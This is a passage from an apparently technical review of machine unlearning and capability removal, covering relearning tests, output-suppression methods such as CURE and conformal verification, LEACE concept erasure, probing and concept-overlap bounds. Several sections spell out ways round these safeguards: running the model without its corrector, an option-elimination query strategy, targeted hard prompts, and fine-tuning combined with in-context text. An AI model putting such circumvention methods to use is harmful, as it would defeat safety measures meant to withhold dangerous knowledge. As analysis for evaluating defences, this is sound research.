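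Two other projects use separable weights to control who can use a capability. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a removable module for each of several subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a module leaves a model that approximates one trained on data with that subject filtered out. Covering five combinations of capabilities this way took a fifth of the training that five separately filtered models would need.

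*FlexOlmo* (2025) separates data by owner. Each owner trains an "expert", a block of weights, on private data, and the developer combines the experts without training them together. A user can leave out any expert without retraining. The largest model has 37 billion weights. Adding the owners' experts to one trained on public data improved results by 41 per cent on average across 31 tasks.

Because the experts are trained separately, leaving one out should completely remove the influence of its owner's data, provided that the developer also removes anything the routing between experts learned from those data. Like sharding, this needs no statistical bound. But it removes one owner's dataset rather than a whole topic. If a hospital withdraws its expert, the model loses the hospital's records but keeps what it learned about smoking from public data.

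### What slow relearning shows

A low test score on a topic can mean that the model contains no knowledge of it or that the knowledge is present but hidden. Training the model on the topic again helps distinguish these cases, because hidden knowledge should return quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers that treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks the mechanisms for a behaviour.

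The Wikipedia experiment shows why this test is useful. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 million tokens for a model unlearned after training by representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's activations on the topic towards a random vector. It took 85 million tokens for the weak filter's model and 92 million each for the models from the strict filter and from selective masking. RMU had evidently left most of the biology knowledge in the model.

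In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted relearning for 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to quickly undo circuit breaking, but it did not restore knowledge of the topic in the filtered models.

Such results can refute a claim that a topic is absent, but they cannot prove it. If one attempt restores a topic with a million tokens, the minimum needed is at most a million, but if every attempt so far has failed, a better one may still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more than theirs did. One of their own tests, which altered the model's activations directly, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not in the other format. When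 they combined further training with relevant text in the prompt, all of their defences failed.

The measured amount of training needed to recover a topic also depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about one billion weights. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as a short novel, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is too little text to teach much medicine, so the model had probably learned mostly how medical papers are written. The filtered models in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed hundreds of times as much text to pass a similar test on biology, and *Deep Ignorance* tested recovery with quiz questions. A claim that a topic is hard to relearn therefore means little unless it comes with the test and the amount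 of training.

Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment raises a more basic problem. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered data, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the deleted medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table compares this method with others. Its first column of figures shows how much higher each model's loss was on medical questions than that of a model trained on unfiltered data.

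| Method | Increase in loss on medical questions | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 4.09 | 2,090,000 |

The RMU model scored lowest on the questions but recovered almost as fast as the model with document filtering alone, which confirms that a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The model trained with gradient ascent needed about 20 times as much text to recover as the filtered model, even though it had seen more medical text during training. Its training had made the topic harder to learn than it would be for a model that simply knew no medicine.

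If a model needs far more training than the reference to relearn a topic, that is an advantage for someone who releases its weights and worries about misuse. As evidence that the topic is absent, however, needing far more training is almost as suspicious as needing far less. Let T be the set of models that match the unfiltered model after training on 200,000 tokens of medical papers. The filtered model is in T and the gradient-ascent model is not. If repeated runs gave the same results, the gradient-ascent model would fail the (ε, δ) inequality for any small ε and δ, with the filtered model as its reference. It would also fail the influence reading of absence, because the deleted documents directly shaped its weights.

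Measuring how much training a model needs to relearn a topic is still the best available test for hidden knowledge, because it can expose knowledge that questioning the model or measuring its loss can miss. The test is most informative when the same training is applied to the unlearned model and to one that never had the topic. Shilov and colleagues could train a model entirely without Spanish because they had produced the Spanish text themselves and could label all of it. For smoking, the nearest substitute is a model trained on filtered data, which may have learned the topic from documents the filter missed.

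## Guarantees about outputs and internal representations

The guarantees for strings, documents, authors and topics all start from the training data. A developer could instead guarantee something about the finished model, for example that it will not reveal a fact, or that nobody can read the fact from its activations. This does not require a list of the texts the model learned the fact from, but it does require a way to recognize the fact in a reply or an activation.

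### A tolerance for every prompt

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, write the promise about outputs as an inequality. For every prompt x and every fact k on a list, the unlearned model must satisfy

> P[the reply to x reveals k] ≤ ε

while its general abilities stay about the same. Here ε is the permitted chance of a leak, unlike the ε of a certificate. If it is 0.01, no prompt can draw a listed fact out of the model more than about once in a hundred attempts.

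This is close to the prompting reading of absence, but Kim and colleagues treat it only as a goal. They test their method, CURE, but don't prove that it satisfies the inequality for any particular ε, and no test can cover every prompt.

CURE leaves the original weights unchanged and checks the model's draft answer. A word-based search retrieves the listed facts closest to the question and the draft, and a small set of added weights, the corrector, rewrites the draft if it reveals any of them. This helps with indirect questions. For example, one listed fact is that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, is a civil engineer. The question "What career does the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books pursue?" does not name her, so a filter on questions may let it through, but the draft contains "civil engineer".

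The researchers tested this on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, with 400 questions to forget. On indirect versions of the questions, CURE reduced leaks by 69.2 per cent relative to the original model, compared with 6.7 per cent for RMU and 11.2 per cent for a filter on questions. Nearly a third of the original leaks remained after CURE, even though GPT-4o had only reworded the questions and nobody had searched for the most damaging ones.

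Even if the inequality were proved, it would limit each reply separately, and the risk of a leak would still grow with repeated queries. If every reply leaks with probability 0.01, someone who asks 64 times has a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one leak.

Wrong answers can also reveal a fact. On WMDP-Bio, CURE lowered the share of correct multiple-choice answers from 62 to 0.08 per cent, while 97 per cent of replies still named one of the options. Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time, so the system was avoiding the correct option. If it did so consistently, a user could remove each option it chose, ask again with the rest, and know the answer after three questions.

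### An error rate from calibration prompts

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee, for a randomly drawn prompt rather than every prompt. A second model, the verifier, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it avoids the forbidden subject, and a reply passes if it scores at least 9. If a reply fails, the model receives the verifier's reasons and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

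Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns results on a sample into a bound for new cases, sets the maximum. The developer collects m calibration prompts and counts how many attempts each one needs before a reply passes. For a permitted failure rate α, the maximum is the k-th smallest count, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee is then

> P[the final reply passes] ≥ 1 − α

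Suppose there are 19 calibration prompts and α is 0.1, so the maximum is the 18th smallest count. If a new prompt comes from the same source, its count is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The new prompt therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of passing within the maximum, regardless of how the language model works.

The guarantee requires future prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, but an attacker does not choose prompts at random. In one example, a Gemma model with 27 billion weights had to answer questions without revealing anything about J. K. Rowling. The model needed two or three attempts for questions about her first novel for adults and her political donations, but 21 for the publication date of the first Harry Potter book. If such hard questions make up the 10 per cent that may fail, someone who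 asks only those could succeed every time without violating the guarantee.

The guarantee is also easy to meet. When the attempts run out, the system returns its best-scoring reply, even though that reply failed. A fixed refusal would be safer, since the verifier's instructions count a refusal as perfect evasion. A system that refused every question would satisfy the bound with α = 0, so the bound by itself places no limit on how much useful help is lost. (In the experiments, performance on questions the model was supposed to keep answering stayed close to the original.)

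With a target of 90 per cent, the share of replies that passed across 14 combinations of model and test ranged from 80.7 to 96.4 per cent, and was below the target in half of them. This is consistent with the theorem, which averages over all possible calibration sets. With 40 calibration prompts, for example, the true pass rate typically varies by about five percentage points. A stricter calibration procedure in the paper's appendix limits this variation but needs more attempts. Even the standard procedure allowed up to 100 attempts in one case, though the averages were between 3 and 20.

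An output can pass the verifier and still reveal forbidden information. In the experiments, the verifier was Gemini 3 Pro, and its prompt included the forbidden person's name and the true answer. In practice, users' questions do not come with the true answer, so verification would be harder.

If the verifier misjudges the final reply with probability at most η, independently of its content, the bound becomes (1 − α)(1 − η). When α and η are both 0.1, it falls to 81 per cent. To restore 90 per cent when η is 0.05, the developer has to lower α to about 0.053.

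Repeated attempts make η easy to underestimate, because the system stops as soon as a reply passes. If the model leaks every time on some question and the verifier misses one leak in ten, a leaking reply has an 88 per cent chance of passing within 20 attempts. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that the true rate stayed above the bound when they flipped 10 per cent of the verdicts at random, but their model could usually produce an acceptable reply.

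CURE and the conformal method only suppress facts, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the corrector or the verifier.

### Erasing a concept from activations

Linear concept erasure edits a model's activations. Belrose and colleagues introduced a well-known method, LEACE, in 2023. Let x be an activation and z a label that is 1 if the text carries the concept and 0 otherwise. LEACE relies on a theorem that if every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z, no linear classifier can predict z with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy commonly used to train language models.

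Zero covariance means activations have the same average with and without the concept, so a linear classifier's scores also have the same average in both groups. Replacing each group's scores with this average never raises the average of a convex loss (Jensen's inequality), so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

Four texts with two-dimensional activations show how the erasure works:

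| Text | Carries the concept | Activation | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | yes | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | no | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | no | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The average activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it. LEACE finds the linear adjustment that removes the covariance with the smallest average squared change. The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for texts with the concept and −1 for the others. LEACE subtracts this difference from the first coordinate, so every activation moves by one unit. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also remove the covariance, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

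After the erasure, texts 1 and 3 have identical activations, as do texts 2 and 4, so no classifier of any kind can recover the concept. Usually erasure is less complete. Suppose the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the covariance is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 whenever the concept is present and −1 whenever it is absent. A language model's later layers are nonlinear and could compute this product.

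The linear rule "present if the coordinates add up to more than 1" is right for three of the four points, whereas a constant guess is right for two. The theorem still holds because it covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one.

Ruling out every classifier would mean giving both groups the same distribution of activations, which is the independence that Xu and Strohmer require for tables. Equal distributions are much harder to check than equal averages. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, checking averages takes 4,096 comparisons, but even if each coordinate could only be high or low, comparing distributions would involve 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations.

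LEACE also needs a column of labels z, like "smoker". It can be much shorter than the list of positions needed for D′, since a few thousand labelled passages may be enough to estimate the covariance. But the guarantee extends only to text like the labelled sample. If the sample includes text from cigarette packets and medical papers but no obituaries, the covariance may not be zero for obituaries.

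Even where the erasure works, the later weights that link smoking to lungs may remain, so the model could still relearn the fact quickly.

### Information that the output layer ignores

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) analyses how a model can stop giving an answer and still hold it in its activations. The output layer uses the last hidden state, R, to compute a score for every possible next token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which don't change if the same amount is added to every score. If moving R in some direction v raises every score by nearly the same amount, information stored along v hardly affects the output.

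Let S be the sensitive information, such as the correct answer to a question. The position of R along v is a part μ that depends on S, plus noise with variance τ². In this theorem, ε measures how unevenly a unit step along v changes the scores. The two bounds are

> Hidden state: I(S; R) ≥ ½·ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)
>
> Output: I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε²·Var(μ)

where Z is the next token and C is the context, meaning the prompt and the tokens generated so far. N(μ) is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ follows a bell curve. For a variance of 3, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least one bit about S, while the output carries at most about 0.0004 bits beyond the context. Because ε depends on the output layer and μ on the earlier layers, unlearning could make ε small without removing anything from R.

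The theorem requires the noise to be independent of both the context and S, but in the model the researchers describe, the context completely determines R. The noise is what remains of R after subtracting μ, so the context and S determine it too, and it can be independent of them only if it is constant. The proof would suit a model that adds random noise to its activations.

The output bound also compares the wrong quantities. Once the context is known, the next token depends only on chance, so it carries no further information about S, even in a model that answers every question correctly. The measure is therefore already zero before unlearning and cannot show that unlearning suppressed anything. If S has finitely many possible values, as with a fixed list of answers, N(μ) and the lower bound are both zero.

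Even without the theorem, a simple example shows that a guarantee about outputs may not cover internal representations. If the output layer uses only the first coordinate of an activation and the second coordinate stores the answer, the answer can be recovered from the activation even though the outputs reveal nothing about it. Only experiments can establish whether unlearned models retain information in this way.

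Reisizadeh and colleagues attached a new output layer, or probe, to each layer of several unlearned models. They trained these probes on 80 per cent of the material to be forgotten and tested them on the other 20 per cent. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a Llama 2 model unlearned with negative preference optimization answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On news articles, three of the five unlearning methods reduced the model's score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to at most 0.3, yet probes on several layers still recovered a significant amount of the text.

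RMU seemed robust in earlier work that used a linear probe to choose between multiple-choice options, but it leaked more when the new probes generated written answers. The new probes are also linear, each a single weight matrix, so this result does not show that nonlinear classifiers can recover more.

Some of the recovered answers may come from the probe's own training. For Llama 2, the probe has about 131 million weights, and its training questions are closely related to its test questions. Running the same probe on a model that had never seen the material would show how much the probe learns from its own training, but the researchers compared the unlearned models only with the original and with one another.

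PARS, the paper's own method, trains a model to resist probes on four layers at once. On TOFU, the resulting model leaked on 13.0 per cent of questions when it answered once, but on 73.7 per cent when at least one of 64 sampled answers had to leak. The original model leaked on 84.3 per cent by the 64-answer measure, so the reduction there is far smaller than the 82.7 per cent claimed in the paper's introduction.

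PARS also seems to leave a trace. On a score that estimates whether a model was trained on a text, the original model got −1.8, other unlearning methods got between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS got −104.6. The researchers count a lower score as better, but a model that had never seen the texts would probably not assign them such low probabilities. Someone could use such a score to identify what the model was supposed to forget.

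Mutual information also cannot measure how much a hidden state encodes about a single fact, because S has to vary. The answer to "Does smoking damage the lungs?" is always "yes", so by this definition every model's hidden state carries zero information about it.

### The cost of removing an overlapping concept

If two concepts share activations, removing one may damage the other. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on this damage for text-to-image diffusion models. It defines a concept's region as the set of activations, at one layer and one step of generation, for prompts that produce a picture of the concept, plus a small margin around them. The overlap κ is the share of the region of the concept being removed that other concepts' regions also cover.

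After the edit, no prompt may produce the target with a probability above ε. The damage γ is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for other concepts. The theorem states that

> γ ≥ κ·(1 − ε)/L

where L limits how fast the probability of producing a concept can change as activations move. A prompt that used to produce a horse every time must now do so with a probability of at most ε. Its activation must therefore move by at least (1 − ε)/L, and the edit moves other concepts' activations in the shared region too. Wang and colleagues estimate that L is about 0.174 and that κ is 0.81 for horses. With ε = 0.05, activations for horses must move by at least 5.5 units and those for other concepts by an average of at least 4.4. For castles, where κ is 0.27, the second figure is only about 1.5.

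The bound depends on every successful edit changing activations at the chosen layer. The six methods that Wang and colleagues checked did change them, but an edit to later layers, or a filter that blocks finished pictures of horses, could succeed without changing them. The researchers estimated L by varying the prompts given to the original model, which does not test this assumption for edited models.

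A large κ also does not imply a large γ, because κ is a share of the target's region and γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. If horses overlap almost entirely with ponies but with nothing else, κ is large, but the average damage across a thousand other concepts could be tiny. The proof therefore has to assume that a share κ of the other prompts also falls in the overlap.

In experiments with 13 methods, none averaged both more than 90 per cent on erasing the named target and more than 80 per cent on preserving its neighbours. The table shows the results for STEREO, the method that erased named targets most completely.

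| Target | Estimated overlap | Some of its neighbours | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace | 32% |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx | 28% |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, donkey | 15% |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda | 14% |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador | 2% |

The ordering fits the theorem, but all five neighbours that the researchers found for "dog", including labrador, are kinds of dog, and a model without the concept of a dog should fail to draw them. Part of what the researchers counted as damage is therefore successful erasure, and the overlap is high partly because the target contains its neighbours. Losing donkeys along with horses is a clearer case of damage. The estimates also depend on the generation step. For castles, the overlap was 0.77 at an early step and 0.20 at a late one, although the ranking of concepts was fairly stable.

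A version of the theorem for text would need a test of whether a reply expresses the concept, because that test defines the region. The chance of expressing the concept would have to change smoothly with the activations at some layer, even though adding the single token "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Every method would also have to move those activations, which CURE and the conformal method do not. Enough prompts about other subjects would also have to fall in the overlap.

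This last condition is plausible for some subjects. Ronchetti (2026) argues in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that harmful and harmless technical texts share vocabulary, sentence structure and much of their representation in a model's early and middle layers. Ronchetti's method protects the directions that account for 95 per cent of the variation in harmless activations by restricting weight changes to the remaining directions. At the edited layer, the changes have no effect on an activation that lies entirely within the protected directions.

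This guarantee protects harmless uses but does not ensure that harmful ones are removed. Suppose harmless activations lie along the first coordinate and a harmful activation is (3, 1). The edit can act only on its second coordinate, which accounts for a tenth of its squared length. In Ronchetti's tests, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent on a Qwen model, but only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent on a Gemma model. Neither model lost accuracy on the matching harmless questions.

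### An internal feature as the missing column

Text has no column for a concept, but a model's activations might provide one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, are active mainly on one recognizable subject.

Suppose one feature were active on every text that conveys the harm of smoking, including the obituaries and novels that only hint at it. Running the model over its training data would give a value of this feature at every position, and these values would form a column. Nobody would have to mark the texts by hand, because the autoencoder learns without labels, and the feature would identify them regardless of wording. A developer could delete these texts to obtain D′, or set the feature to zero while the model runs.

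SAeUron does the latter for image models by switching off a small number of features for each concept. When Wang and colleagues tested it on four animals, an average of 22 per cent of prompts that named the animal still produced it, as did 28 per cent of prompts that only hinted at it, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. The method preserved only 59 per cent of neighbouring concepts on average, and this figure varied widely between animals. The selected features therefore missed part of each concept and included parts of others. For castles, the published features included none to switch off.

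These results concern images, and a longer list of features for each concept might cover more. For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues object that such methods assume sensitive information is concentrated in identifiable directions and do not guarantee that none remains elsewhere. No feature captures any part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Measuring how many relevant texts a feature misses would also require finding those texts without using the feature, as with a filter.

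A feature also reflects what a model recognizes after training, which may differ from the data it learned the concept from. For example, a feature for Paris would probably not have been active on the first distances GPT-3.5 was trained on for City 50337, because the model had not yet inferred that the city was Paris.
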